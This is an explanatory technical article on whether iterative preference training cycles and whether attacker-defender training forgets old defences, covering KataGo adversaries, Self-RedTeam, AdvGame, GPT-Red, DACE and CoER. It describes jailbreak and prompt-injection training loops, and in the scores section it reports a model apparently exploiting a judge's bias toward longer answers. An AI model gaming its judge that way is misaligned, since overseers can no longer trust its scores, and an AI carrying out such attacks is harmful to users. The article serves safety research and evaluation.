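After 37 steps, the model has gone once around the loop and is farther from equilibrium than when it started. Each model beats its predecessor by at most 0.15 percentage points, but the model at step 37 wins only 49.4% of comparisons against the model at step 12.

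The length of a lap follows from what one step does near the even mixture. Let d(A), d(B) and d(C) be the amounts by which the three probabilities differ from a third. To a close approximation, a step adds (ηc/3)(d(B) − d(C)) to d(A), and the other two follow the same pattern. Together, these changes multiply the deviations by the complex number

1 ± iηc/√3

Multiplying by a complex number rotates and stretches. With η = 1 and c = 0.3, each step rotates the mixture by 9.8 degrees and enlarges the deviations by 1.5%. A full rotation therefore takes between 36 and 37 steps and enlarges the deviations by about 72%.

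The mixture also spirals outward when it starts far from the centre. Each step multiplies the product of the three probabilities, which measured evenness in the replicator equation, by exp(1.5η)/Z³, where Z is the average of exp(ηw) over the current model's answers. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, Z exceeds exp(0.5η) unless all the win rates are equal. The product therefore falls at every step, whatever the value of η. In continuous time it would stay constant, but a discrete step follows a straight line off the curved orbit and lands outside it.

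### Anchoring the model to a reference

Developers usually add a KL penalty, which is a training cost for moving a model's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. With a penalty of weight τ (tau), the update becomes

new p(y) ∝ p(y)^(1−ητ) × ref(y)^(ητ) × exp(η w(y))

where ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer. If the reference gives all three answers equally often, the multiplier becomes 1 − ητ ± iηc/√3. Deviations shrink if its length is below one, which means that

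2τ > η(τ² + c²/3)

With η = 1 in the 80% example, any penalty τ above about 0.015 and up to 1 meets the condition. At τ = 0.01 the deviations still grow by about 20% a lap, while at τ = 0.05 they shrink by about 70%. If the step size η exceeds √3/c, or about 5.8 here, no value of τ meets the condition.

Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, proved a more general version of this result, in which the reference can partly follow the current model and some of the compared answers can come from a fixed source. Oscillation becomes more likely when the reference follows the model more closely, when the steps are larger, and when more of the answers come from the current model. If the reference is always the current model, the even mixture is unstable for every step size.

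That last case is common in practice. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without first training a separate scoring model. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes an iterative version in which each round's model becomes the next round's reference. The penalty for moving away from the reference then limits the size of each step but does not pull the model back towards a fixed reference.

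Chen, He and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence from any starting mixture. In the 80% example with η = 1, it requires τ to be above 0.26, compared with the 0.015 needed near equilibrium. They describe the condition as conservative, so weaker penalties may also work from distant starting points.

To test the update on more realistic preferences, Chen, He and colleagues built tables of four answers from a collection of human ratings. For each pair of answers, they picked one rated quality at random and converted the difference in ratings into a win probability. This produced 118 tables with cyclic preferences. Over 3,000 simulated steps, oscillations grew stronger when the reference followed the model more closely or the steps were larger. The simulations did not involve training a language model. Comparing different pairs on different qualities also makes cyclic preferences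 easier to produce.

The same update can destroy diversity even when preferences don't form a loop. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With η = 1 and no fixed reference, the odds of the model giving A rise by about 11% a step. Starting from equal odds, the probability of A reaches 99% after 46 steps, although 40% of people still prefer B. A penalty of τ = 0.05 towards an even reference would hold that probability to about 88%. Chen, He and colleagues proved that a model with no fixed anchor collapses onto the top answer under a broad class of transitive preferences.

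### Nash learning and the model that gets released

In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed treating preference optimization as a game between two models, each trained to produce the answer that the judge prefers. Their approach, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for the equilibrium of this game instead of the highest-scoring answer, because an equilibrium exists even when the preferences form a loop.

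*Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) explains that Munos's method stabilizes training by blending the current model with a fixed reference. The final model converges, but to the equilibrium of a game that includes the KL penalty. In the 80% example, suppose the reference gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. With a strong penalty (τ = 0.3), the equilibrium is 54% A, 16% B and 30% C. A rival that always answered C would beat this model 61% of the time.

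Wu and colleagues aim for the equilibrium of the original game, without a fixed reference model. They prove that the average of the models from all rounds approaches this equilibrium if the step size η is proportional to one over the square root of the planned number of rounds. As with fictitious play, the guarantee does not cover the last model, which is the one developers usually release.

As the table above shows, the probabilities averaged over the first 37 models (steps 0 to 36) are 33.3%, 33.9% and 32.7%. The best single reply wins only 50.4% of the time against this average, compared with 55.2% against the model at step 37. To release the average, a developer would have to store every model and pick one at random for each prompt. Wang and colleagues cite the storage and computation this requires as the reason to look for methods whose last iterate converges.

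### Making the last model converge

Wang and colleagues' method periodically moves the reference. In theory, each round of training solves the game with a KL penalty towards the current reference, and the solution becomes the next reference. They proved that each solution is closer to the original equilibrium than the one before. In the example with the 60% reference, repeating the process once lowers the best reply's win rate from 61% to 58%.

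The reference should move only after training has nearly solved the penalized game. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to detect, so their program moves the reference after a preset number of training steps.

The program also simplifies the method in a way that can undo its benefit. It keeps the opponent fixed during each round and uses the same earlier model as both opponent and reference. Fully optimizing a round's objective would give the plain update from the start of this section, with η equal to one divided by the penalty weight. That update spirals outward in a three-answer loop, so the convergence proof does not show that the version used on language models would settle.

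Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, studied an alternative that needs no KL penalty towards a fixed reference. Their optimistic update assumes that the latest change in win rates will continue, so in effect it replaces the latest win rates with twice the latest minus the previous ones. In the 80% loop, C's win rate peaks while A is the most common answer, then declines. Projecting this decline forward makes training stop favouring C earlier, so the model overshoots less.

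With η = 1, the plain update enlarges deviations from the even mixture by about 72% per cycle, while the optimistic update shrinks them by about 43%. Chen, Zhou and colleagues proved that the last model converges if the steps are small enough and some equilibrium gives every answer a positive probability. The second condition fails if even one answer to a prompt loses to all the others. Even when the models converge, they may oscillate for a long time first.

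Chen, Zhou and colleagues tested the method on artificial games with 10 or 100 possible answers. It came closer to equilibrium than the alternatives, but the team lacked the computing resources to try it on a language model. Wu's and Wang's methods failed to converge in the same tests. Both need an inner training loop to approximate each update, and the team suggests that the ten steps it allowed for this loop may have been too few.

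### Answers that never get compared

The updates above assume that every answer's win rate is known, but in practice training gets information only about answers that the model produces. Wu and colleagues sample five answers per prompt, so an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from about 95% of these sets of five. As a model spirals outward, the answer that would beat its most probable one can become too rare to be sampled. Training may then lose that answer, much as a small population loses a type by chance.

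Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that sampling from successive models can fail to find important answers. In a game they constructed, the number of samples needed grows exponentially as the KL penalty gets weaker. Their formula implies that at a penalty weight of 0.01, a run with fewer than about 1.8 billion samples has at least a 90% chance of staying well away from equilibrium. At a weight of 0.1, the formula gives no useful minimum.

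Nan and colleagues' remedy is to train an additional model, the explorer, to find opponents that expose poorly understood parts of the game. They report that a practical version improved Llama-3-8B-Instruct more than existing methods did on several benchmarks. This supports exploration as a training technique, but the scores do not show that it prevented a cycle.

Deliberate exploration is not always necessary. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes each answer by a list of numerical features and assumes that the available answers cover these features well. It proves that training can then learn efficiently by always using the best strategy according to its current estimates. This is compatible with Nan and colleagues' result because, in their difficult case, the useful information is in answers that the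 model rarely gives.

### Committing to a single answer

An equilibrium model may answer the same question differently each time. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this randomness is undesirable where users need consistent and decisive answers. They propose a game in which a Leader answers first, and a Follower sees that answer and tries to give a better one. The Leader learns to give answers that compare well with the Follower's.

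The example from the previous section illustrates the difference: 40% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C, 35% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Bradley-Terry scores put B first. The Nash equilibrium chooses A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. The Leader always chooses A, because A loses to its strongest rival 60% of the time, compared with 65% for B and 75% for C.

The Leader's consistent choice of A is predictable, so a rival can answer with C and win 60% of comparisons. No rival can beat the Nash mixture more than half the time on average. Which solution is better depends on whether the developer cares more about consistency or about performance against the worst possible opponent.

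The Follower can also help a user who rejects the first answer find one they like. Suppose the three groups of annotators are equally large, the Leader chooses at random, and the user prefers A. Three independent draws from the Nash mixture include A 70% of the time. The Follower always replies with the answer that beats the previous one, and because the preferences form a loop, the Leader's answer and two replies cover all three options.

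Taking turns could also remove the cause of cycling. If the Follower always found the best reply, each of the Leader's answers would have a fixed score, its win rate against that reply. The Leader would only need to find the answer with the highest score. In practice, both players learn at the same time, so the Follower's replies are imperfect and keep changing. Pásztor and colleagues make the Follower learn faster, but their method is guaranteed to converge only for the average of the models, not for the last one.

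In the experiments, one small language model played both roles. The Leader tied with a model trained by Nash learning, winning 50.3% of comparisons, and the Follower beat the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time. A larger version of the Follower did well on AlpacaEval, but its accuracy on a test of following precise instructions fell from 67.5% before this training to 61.9% after it.

### Scores from round to round

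Wu and colleagues ran three rounds of their method, SPPO, on a version of Mistral 7B, with about 20,000 prompts per round. A small judge model, PairRM, picked the best and worst of five answers to each prompt. They also ran iterative DPO and iterative IPO, a related method that does not assume Bradley-Terry scores. In the table, AlpacaEval is the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, adjusted for answer length. The last three rows show the average score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning.

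| Test and method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, SPPO | 17.1% | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% |
| AlpacaEval, DPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% |
| AlpacaEval, IPO | 17.1% | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% |
| Six tests, SPPO | 65.7% | 66.7% | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| Six tests, DPO | 65.7% | 65.6% | 65.4% | 64.5% |
| Six tests, IPO | 65.7% | 66.5% | 64.7% | 64.7% |

SPPO improved steadily on AlpacaEval, but its average on the six tests fell in the last round. Its score on MT-Bench, another benchmark, fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and then recovered to 7.59. The other two methods got worse on both measures in the table after the first or second round. DPO's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 41.9% to 32.3% over the three rounds.

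These declines can occur without a cycle, because a model can keep scoring higher with its judge while getting worse by other standards, even if the judge ranks all answers consistently. IPO's answers grew from about 1,700 characters to 2,800, and Wu and colleagues suspect that it was exploiting PairRM's bias toward longer answers. PairRM ranked IPO's final model above SPPO's, although IPO scored lower on the outside benchmarks. Wu and colleagues also mention that training on preferences may reduce general ability.

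In direct comparisons between saved models from different rounds, judged by PairRM, newer models beat previous ones with all three methods. This is the right kind of comparison for finding a loop, but PairRM had also guided the training.

Wang and colleagues compared the model from each round with the starting model. Over three rounds of safety training on the small model Gemma 2B, the trained model's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 51.8% to 69.9% and then 79.5%. Its loss rate fell from 21.7% to 9.6%, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The model had not returned to its starting point. But these figures don't show whether the third-round model would beat the first-round model, and a consistent ranking is especially likely on a single quality such as safety.

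A four-round run on Llama 3 8B gave smaller and less regular changes. The average over six difficult benchmarks rose from 33.2% to 34.0%, dipping slightly in the second round. The score on a test of multistep reasoning fell from 42.3% to 40.9%. The score on difficult mathematics started at 4.9% and was 5.0%, 4.6%, 5.5% and 5.1% after the four successive rounds. Changes this small could easily be noise.

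Later work has not used much longer runs. *S-SPPO* (2026) also trains for three rounds, keeping the checkpoint with the highest PairRM win rate at the end of each. This selection may prevent a bad checkpoint from entering the next round, but a model that is going in circles can also keep passing it.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* starts training with the transitive part of the preference signal and gradually adds the cyclic part. This should help the model discard generally poor answers before balancing good ones. The paper's best adjusted AlpacaEval result was 44.75%, higher than the SPPO results it was compared with. Because this is a peak score, it does not show whether the last model had settled.

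### What three or four rounds can reveal

No published study appears to show repeated preference optimization returning a language model to answers it had stopped giving. This is weak evidence against such cycles, because few experiments have tested for them and the runs have been short.

It is hard to say how much of a lap three rounds would cover. If each round were one step with η = 1, they would cover about a twelfth of a lap in the 80% loop. The model would move from 40% A, 30% B and 30% C to 39% A, 28% B and 33% C, which would be very difficult to detect. A lap takes longer when preferences are weaker, about 218 steps if each answer beats the next only 55% of the time.

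But Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. If training carried out that update exactly, the same starting model would answer C almost every time after one round, B after the second and third, and A after the fourth. Real training moves the model much less, because it makes only a limited number of small changes to the network's weights. We therefore cannot tell from the number of rounds alone how far around a loop a model could have travelled.

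Three rounds also produce only four models, including the starting one, so there are only four trios in which to look for a loop. Rare loops on individual prompts barely affect overall win rates, so the model could be cycling on some prompts while improving on most others.

Rising and falling scores alone would not prove a cycle. *TPMM-DPO* attributes oscillating performance in iterative DPO to noisy preferences, whose errors enter the reference model and carry over into later rounds. A convincing test would require saving dozens of models, comparing every pair on the same prompts (780 pairs for 40 models), and checking whether abandoned kinds of answer return in a regular order. Repeating the run with a judge whose preferences are transitive would help distinguish cycling from other causes of instability.

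## Attackers and defenders trained against each other: whether earlier robustness is kept

In preference optimization, a model's answers compete with each other for a judge's approval. Developers also train models in pairs, in which an attacker writes inputs meant to make a defender misbehave and the defender learns to resist them. In a jailbreak, the attacker rewrites a harmful request so that the defender answers it instead of refusing. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in something the defender reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email.

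In each round, the attacker writes attacks, the defender responds, and a judge, often another model, decides which attacks succeeded. Training then makes successful attacks or safe responses more likely, depending on which model is learning. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) and *MAGIC* (2026), the two models take turns learning, each while the other's weights stay fixed. MAGIC's training data also contains as many harmless requests as harmful ones, which matters because a defender that faced only attacks could win by refusing everything.

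The chatbot in the first section's example lost a defence after attackers moved on to new attacks. The same can happen in this training loop, because the attacker drops whatever stops working. If the attacker uses an old kind of attack only once in 10,000 attempts, and the defender trains on 1,000 attacks per round, the defender sees that kind about once every ten rounds and gets almost no practice against it. The yeast described earlier lost its immunity in much the same way, after the toxin disappeared from its surroundings.

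If the defender has lost its defence against an old attack, an attacker that keeps trying old attacks would find the gap. The defender would then have to relearn the defence, which could start a cycle. The gap would go undetected if the attacker had narrowed to a few other attacks.

A later failure is forgetting only if an earlier version resisted the same attack. If a variant of an old attack succeeds, the defence may have been too narrow from the start, and a completely new attack may exploit a weakness that was always there.

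### A weak player that beats KataGo

Go is the most thoroughly tested example. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by self-play and is far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat it. Each adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The adversary could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but had no access to the weights.

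The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Its training used 0.13% as much compute as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under computer scoring rules.

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo to block such passes and trained a second adversary, which made it misjudge large ring-shaped groups of stones. This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits (steps of search) per move, and 72% at ten million. The paper calls it the cyclic adversary because of the shape of the stones, not because of loops in a payoff matrix.

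Neither adversary is good at Go. KataGo beats amateurs, the adversaries beat KataGo, and amateurs beat the adversaries, which makes a three-way loop. Wang and colleagues describe losses to amateurs for the passing adversary and, in a footnote, for their adversaries in general. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) also describe such losses for the ring adversary, so the loop does not depend on the passing trick.

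The loop is weak evidence against the expectation that comparisons involving very strong Go programs are mostly transitive, though Wang and colleagues present it as evidence against that view. The spinning-top hypothesis is about how common loops are, and this one involves a single opponent built for the purpose. The result does show that a program near the top can belong to a loop with very weak players, and that a deliberate search can find one. None of the three players is an earlier generation of another, so the loop doesn't show a descendant losing to its ancestor.

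### KataGo after the defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer added a defence against the ring attack by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions based on it. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary no longer won any games against the defended networks. Researchers then trained new adversaries against them.

| KataGo network | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
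|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | Original ring adversary | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Another retrained ring adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | "Gift" adversary | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Ring adversary with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits, so KataGo is superhuman at all of these settings. The rows do not form a trend, because both the adversaries and the amount of search differ between them.

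The gift adversary exploits a different mistake, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recovering. The attack was newly discovered, but the weakness may have existed before the defence. Playing the gift adversary against older networks would show whether it did. The gift adversary does worse than the ring adversaries when KataGo searches more deeply.

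In February 2024, the developer added positions from the gift adversary and the December ring adversary to the training data. The 56% in the last row is from after this change. It shows that the old kind of weakness survived in a new form, because KataGo had learned to handle particular rings without learning the general principle. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against. The weakness is not a case of forgetting, since no earlier version of KataGo is known to have resisted the larger rings.

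Tseng and colleagues also built a Go program around a transformer, the type of network used in language models, instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A retrained ring adversary still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, so the convolutional network is not the cause of the weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play, because a program that meets only opponents that play like it may never face the positions that would expose its mistake.

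### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer added attacks to the training data by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated the process and repeated it for nine rounds. In each round, they first trained the defender, which played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved defender.

With at least 16 visits per move, each defender usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and every earlier one. At 256 visits, defenders quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the latest adversary. Adversaries usually beat all the earlier defenders. Defenders therefore did well against past attackers and badly against future ones, as did bacteria evolving alongside viruses in the laboratory. This pattern is a sign of accumulating improvements, not of a cycle.

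According to Tseng and colleagues, the defenders kept their earlier robustness because old attacks stayed in their training data. The defenders trained on a window of recent games that was large enough to hold games from every earlier round, even though the adversaries from those rounds no longer played. The experiment cannot show whether a defender would keep its robustness without those games.

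The adversaries had no such help, because they trained for so long that all the games from one round had left the window by the next. They could still beat old defenders, so their newer strategies evidently worked on those too.

The final defender stayed robust to old attacks but was still vulnerable to new ones. The last adversary, trained with 26% as much compute as the defender, won 42% of games against it even at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate defenders, using less than 5% of the defender's training compute. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. Both adversaries used new versions of the ring attack.

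The adversary from round nine beat the defenders from rounds five, six and eight, which had looked much safer because the adversaries trained against them did poorly. Tseng and colleagues conclude that those earlier adversaries had got stuck, so their failures were weak evidence that the defenders were safe.

Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as defending against them, which limits how many attacks a defender can practise against. But Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing, and they suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

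### Self-RedTeam and AdvGame

Language models make the problem harder, because an attacker can write almost anything. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) developed Self-RedTeam, a method in which one model plays both roles. The model rewrites a given request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten request as the defender, without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A judge scores the result, and one role's gain is the other's loss, apart from some adjustments for format and for staying faithful to the original request.

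Liu and colleagues prove that a defender in a Nash equilibrium of the idealized game gives a safe answer to every prompt. They assume that a plain refusal always scores zero and that unsafe answers score below zero. The defender could refuse everything, so its equilibrium score cannot be negative. If any prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could gain by always using that prompt, so the two would not be in equilibrium.

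The theorem describes an equilibrium where training might end, but it does not guarantee that training gets there. "Safe" here means safe according to the judge. As with self-play in games, the latest model can keep changing without reaching the equilibrium, and it could lose old defences as it changes.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGame, which trains an attacker and a defender at the same time as two separate models. Paulus and colleagues object to sharing weights because a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is unsafe as a defender. The AdvGame attacker tries to make the defender answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. They also reject exactly opposite rewards, because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a useful answer.

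| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|
| What it trains | One model in both roles | Separate attacker and defender |
| How it scores results | A score for each exchange | A judge's choice between two results |
| What it keeps from the past | No old opponents | A running average of each model's weights |
| Main measurements | Variety of attacks, safety benchmarks | Safety, usefulness, strength of the attacker against other models |

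AdvGame trains its current models on attacks and answers written by models whose weights are a running average over training. This makes training more stable, but the influence of old versions fades quickly. If the current weights made up 1% of the average at each update, an old version's influence would halve about every 69 updates. The average is also a single model, not a mixture of past opponents as in fictitious play, so it may not reproduce the attacks of any particular earlier version.

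Liu and colleagues found that an attacker trained against a fixed defender narrowed to a few themes, while Self-RedTeam's attacks were 17.8% more varied in meaning. Across 14 benchmarks, the method made attacks up to 95% less successful against models that already had safety training. Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame makes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model much safer without making it less useful.

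These results compare a finished model with its starting point or with other methods, so they may not show whether the model lost resistance to attacks it could withstand halfway through training. Finding such a loss requires testing versions of the defender saved at different points in training against the same set of earlier attacks.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI compared saved versions in this way while developing GPT-Red, a model that looks for prompt injections and jailbreaks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller experiment in which an attacker and a defender trained together. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to block its current approach, then recovered when the attacker found another. Simple attacks tended to appear early and more complex ones later, which suggests progress. But the dips alone could also come from a cycle,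 as could the rising and falling rewards in *PopuLoRA*.

The researchers then tested successive versions of the attacker against earlier and later versions of the defender. Later attackers were almost uniformly better against all of them. The attackers therefore had not lost their ability to beat older defenders by specializing in beating the latest one.

The same comparison is much weaker evidence of whether the defenders forgot anything. A lost defence would appear if an early attacker did better against a late defender than against one from the middle of training. But early attackers were weak, so they might fail to exploit a gap. Replaying individual attacks that a mid-training defender had resisted would be a more sensitive test.

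An attacker trained against one defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, while an attacker trained against many learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight, where they often failed. Training only the attacker made it better against its training opponent but worse against others, and more likely to repeat itself.

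OpenAI used a range of earlier models, up to GPT-5.5, as defenders against GPT-Red, then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had already contributed to several releases. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a public summary of the work, reports that one class of attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% against GPT-5.6. In a separate exercise based on a human competition, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release from GPT-5.3 onwards and was below 4% for GPT-5.6.

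Robustness therefore rose from release to release, with no sign of an overall return to old weaknesses. A particular attack can still become easier while the average attack success rate falls. The comparison also favours GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, while GPT-Red had trained only against older models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, those placed in the conversation itself. This resembles a Go defender's result against the previous round's adversary. A new attacker trained against GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

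In tests on scenarios and classes of attack that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6's success rate at resisting attacks ranged from just over 50% to 89%. These results give some idea of how far its protection extends beyond the attacks used in training.

### What happens without old attacks

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence of forgetting in language models. The paper compares nine methods for training attackers and defenders together, five of which, including Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, replay nothing from earlier rounds. Its own method, also called DACE, stores successful attacks and mixes some of them with new ones when training the defender.

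When Yu and colleagues removed this store, early attacks succeeded against the defender 3.4 times as often as with the full method. The attacker's new attacks still covered 99.1% of 120 combinations of topic and style, so variety among them did not make up for the defender's lack of practice on old ones.

The ratio does not show how serious the loss was, because a rise from 1% to 3.4% and one from 20% to 68% would give the same figure. It is also consistent with two explanations. The defender may have learned to resist the early attacks and then forgotten, or it may never have learned to resist them well without the extra practice. Measuring how often the same attacks succeed throughout training would distinguish between the two.

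Yu and colleagues' formal definition of forgetting has a related problem. It takes the attacks that worked at time t₀ and measures how their success rate has changed by a later time t:

F(t₀, t) = average of (success rate at t − success rate at t₀)

Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time at t₀. The defender learns to resist it, which cuts the success rate to 5%, but then partly forgets, and the rate rises to 60%. The definition gives −20 percentage points, which counts as an improvement, even though the defender has lost 55 points of protection since the rate was 5%. Comparing with the lowest success rate so far would reveal this loss.

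DACE decides which attacks to replay by keeping a count of successes, s, and failures, f, for each one. It estimates the attack's chance of success as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

A new attack enters with one success, so its estimated success rate is two thirds. At the start of each round, the program multiplies each attack's counts of successes and failures by 0.9, so old results count for less. It then draws a random success rate for each attack from the range that is plausible given its record, and replays the attacks with the highest draws. An attack with little recent evidence can therefore be replayed even if its estimate is modest.

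The program deletes an attack when its estimate falls below 45% and its two counts add up to more than 2. If each replay counts as one trial, a new attack that fails in the next two rounds has an estimate of 38% and a total of 2.7, so the program deletes it. The defender could later forget how to resist that attack, and the store would no longer contain it for retraining. Similar attacks may offer some protection, since the final store still covered all 120 combinations.

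Yu and colleagues also tested saved attackers and defenders against each other. No defender failed more than 1.88% of the time against attackers from earlier rounds, and failure rates against attackers from the same round ranged from 1.56% to 3.44%. The same-round rates match 5 to 11 failures in 320 attempts, so small differences between versions could be noise. But the pattern resembles the one in Go, with later defenders more robust and later attackers stronger.

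As in Go, success against old opponents did not extend to all new ones. One outside attack program succeeded 43% of the time against DACE's 7-billion-parameter defender, compared with 55% against MAGIC and 67% against Self-RedTeam. DACE had not trained on attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and these succeeded on 79% of harmful requests when allowed ten attempts at each.

Attackers can lose skills as well. Yu and colleagues tested MAGIC's attacker against four models it had not trained with. Its success rate fell from 44% after 150 training steps to 14% after 300, below the 33% of an untrained attacker. A defender that kept beating this attacker could appear to be improving when the attacker was only getting worse. DACE's attacker, which earned a reward for covering neglected topics and styles, improved from 63% to 68% over the same period.

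### Keeping old attackers instead of old attacks

A stored attacker can adapt to the defender it faces, unlike a stored attack, which is a fixed text. In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) kept up to four past versions of both attacker and defender while training them on prompt injections, much as the AlphaStar league kept past players. Past attackers took part in 25% of the training tasks that included an attack, and past defenders in another 25%. Most of the rest paired the current attacker with the current defender.

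Including past opponents had a small direct benefit. The defender completed 54.8% of its tasks safely with them, compared with 52.9% without them, and the attack success rate was 25.8%, compared with 28.1%. Each figure is the average of three evaluations of a single training run, so another run could give a different gap.

The old attackers were more useful in the next stage. Zhang and colleagues used them to attack two stronger models, then trained the defender to imitate the cases in which those models finished the task safely. The attack success rate fell to 0.2%, compared with 9.0% for a defender trained on the same amount of data, for the same amount of training, with examples from stronger models facing fixed attacks.

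Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the finished defender still resisted old attackers. Four saved attackers each made two attempts at each of 1,187 cases, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded in 5.0% of cases. A defender trained only on examples with fixed attacks, without the joint training, failed in 23.0%. Part of the difference between 5.0% and the earlier 0.2% comes from giving the attackers eight attempts per case instead of one.

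Zhang and colleagues also froze the final defender and continued training one saved attacker against it, as the Go researchers had done. The attacker's success rate never rose above 0.59%. The defender did much better than any of the defended Go programs, but the test started from only one saved attacker. The attacker and defender were also trained from the same base model, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers built on other models might find weaknesses theirs missed.

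## Comparing successive releases: what the usual tests miss

The Go and language-model researchers in the previous section saved many versions of their attackers and defenders, so they could check whether later versions had lost skills. A developer deciding whether to release a model may make far fewer comparisons. If the developer tests each new model only against its predecessor, or only against one fixed baseline, it can record a gain at every release even though the newest model loses to an older one or has become worse at something the comparison leaves out.

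### Five generations, each better than the last

Suppose a developer releases five versions of a chatbot, and a judge prefers each new version's answers to the previous version's 60% of the time. A 60% win rate corresponds to an Elo lead of about 70 points. Four such leads put the fifth version about 280 points above the first, so the Elo formula predicts that it would win 84% of their comparisons. But when the developer compares the two directly, the fifth version wins only 45%. This could happen if answers got longer with each release and the judge preferred longer answers, except when one was several times as long as the other.

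The table gives the full payoff matrix, assuming that every other pairing comes out as the Elo formula predicts.

| | against 1st | against 2nd | against 3rd | against 4th | against 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% | 55% |
| 2nd | 60% | 50% | 40% | 31% | 23% |
| 3rd | 69% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| 4th | 77% | 69% | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 5th | 45% | 77% | 69% | 60% | 50% |

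A developer who tests each version only against its predecessor sees four results of 60%. The ratings fit these results perfectly, but they would fit any four such results, because five ratings have four gaps to adjust. The fit is therefore not evidence that competition among the versions is transitive.

A fixed baseline may not help either. With the third generation as the baseline, the other four score 31%, 40%, 60% and 69%, which looks like steady progress. With the first as the baseline, the later generations score 60%, 69%, 77% and then 45%, which reveals the fifth generation's weakness against the first. But the developer would only choose the right baseline by luck, and Xu and colleagues found that the choice also changes the rankings of real language models.

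If all five pairings have the same number of comparisons, adding the match between the fifth and first generations to the other four shrinks each 70-point lead to about 7 points. The new ratings predict 51% for each of the four results that were 60%, and 54% for the one that was 45%. Every prediction is wrong, and it is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which match caused the errors.

### Tests that would find the problem

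The next table compares several tests on this example. The middle columns give the number of pairings each test needs for a history of five or 20 versions.

| Test | Pairings, 5 versions | Pairings, 20 versions | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version against its predecessor | 4 | 19 | 60% every time |
| Each version against the third | 4 | 19 | Steady gains |
| Newest version's lowest win rate against any older one | 4 | 19 | 45% |
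| Count of three-way loops | 10 | 190 | 3 of 10 trios |
| Share of the matrix that ratings cannot explain | 10 | 190 | 36% |
| Nash averaging | 10 | 190 | 1st, 4th and 5th tie for the top |

The last three tests need the full table. The table grows quickly, but each new release adds only one row. On a fixed set of prompts, the developer can reuse the old models' saved answers. For new prompts or longer conversations, the developer has to keep the old models usable, and if the judge changes, all the earlier comparisons have to be repeated.

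A full tournament can also require a lot of judging. Xu and colleagues' tournament of 20 models took about 610,000 verdicts from one judge. After a correction for answer length, its ranking had a 96.4% rank correlation with human preferences on Chatbot Arena, slightly higher than the 95.0% for AlpacaEval's fixed baseline.

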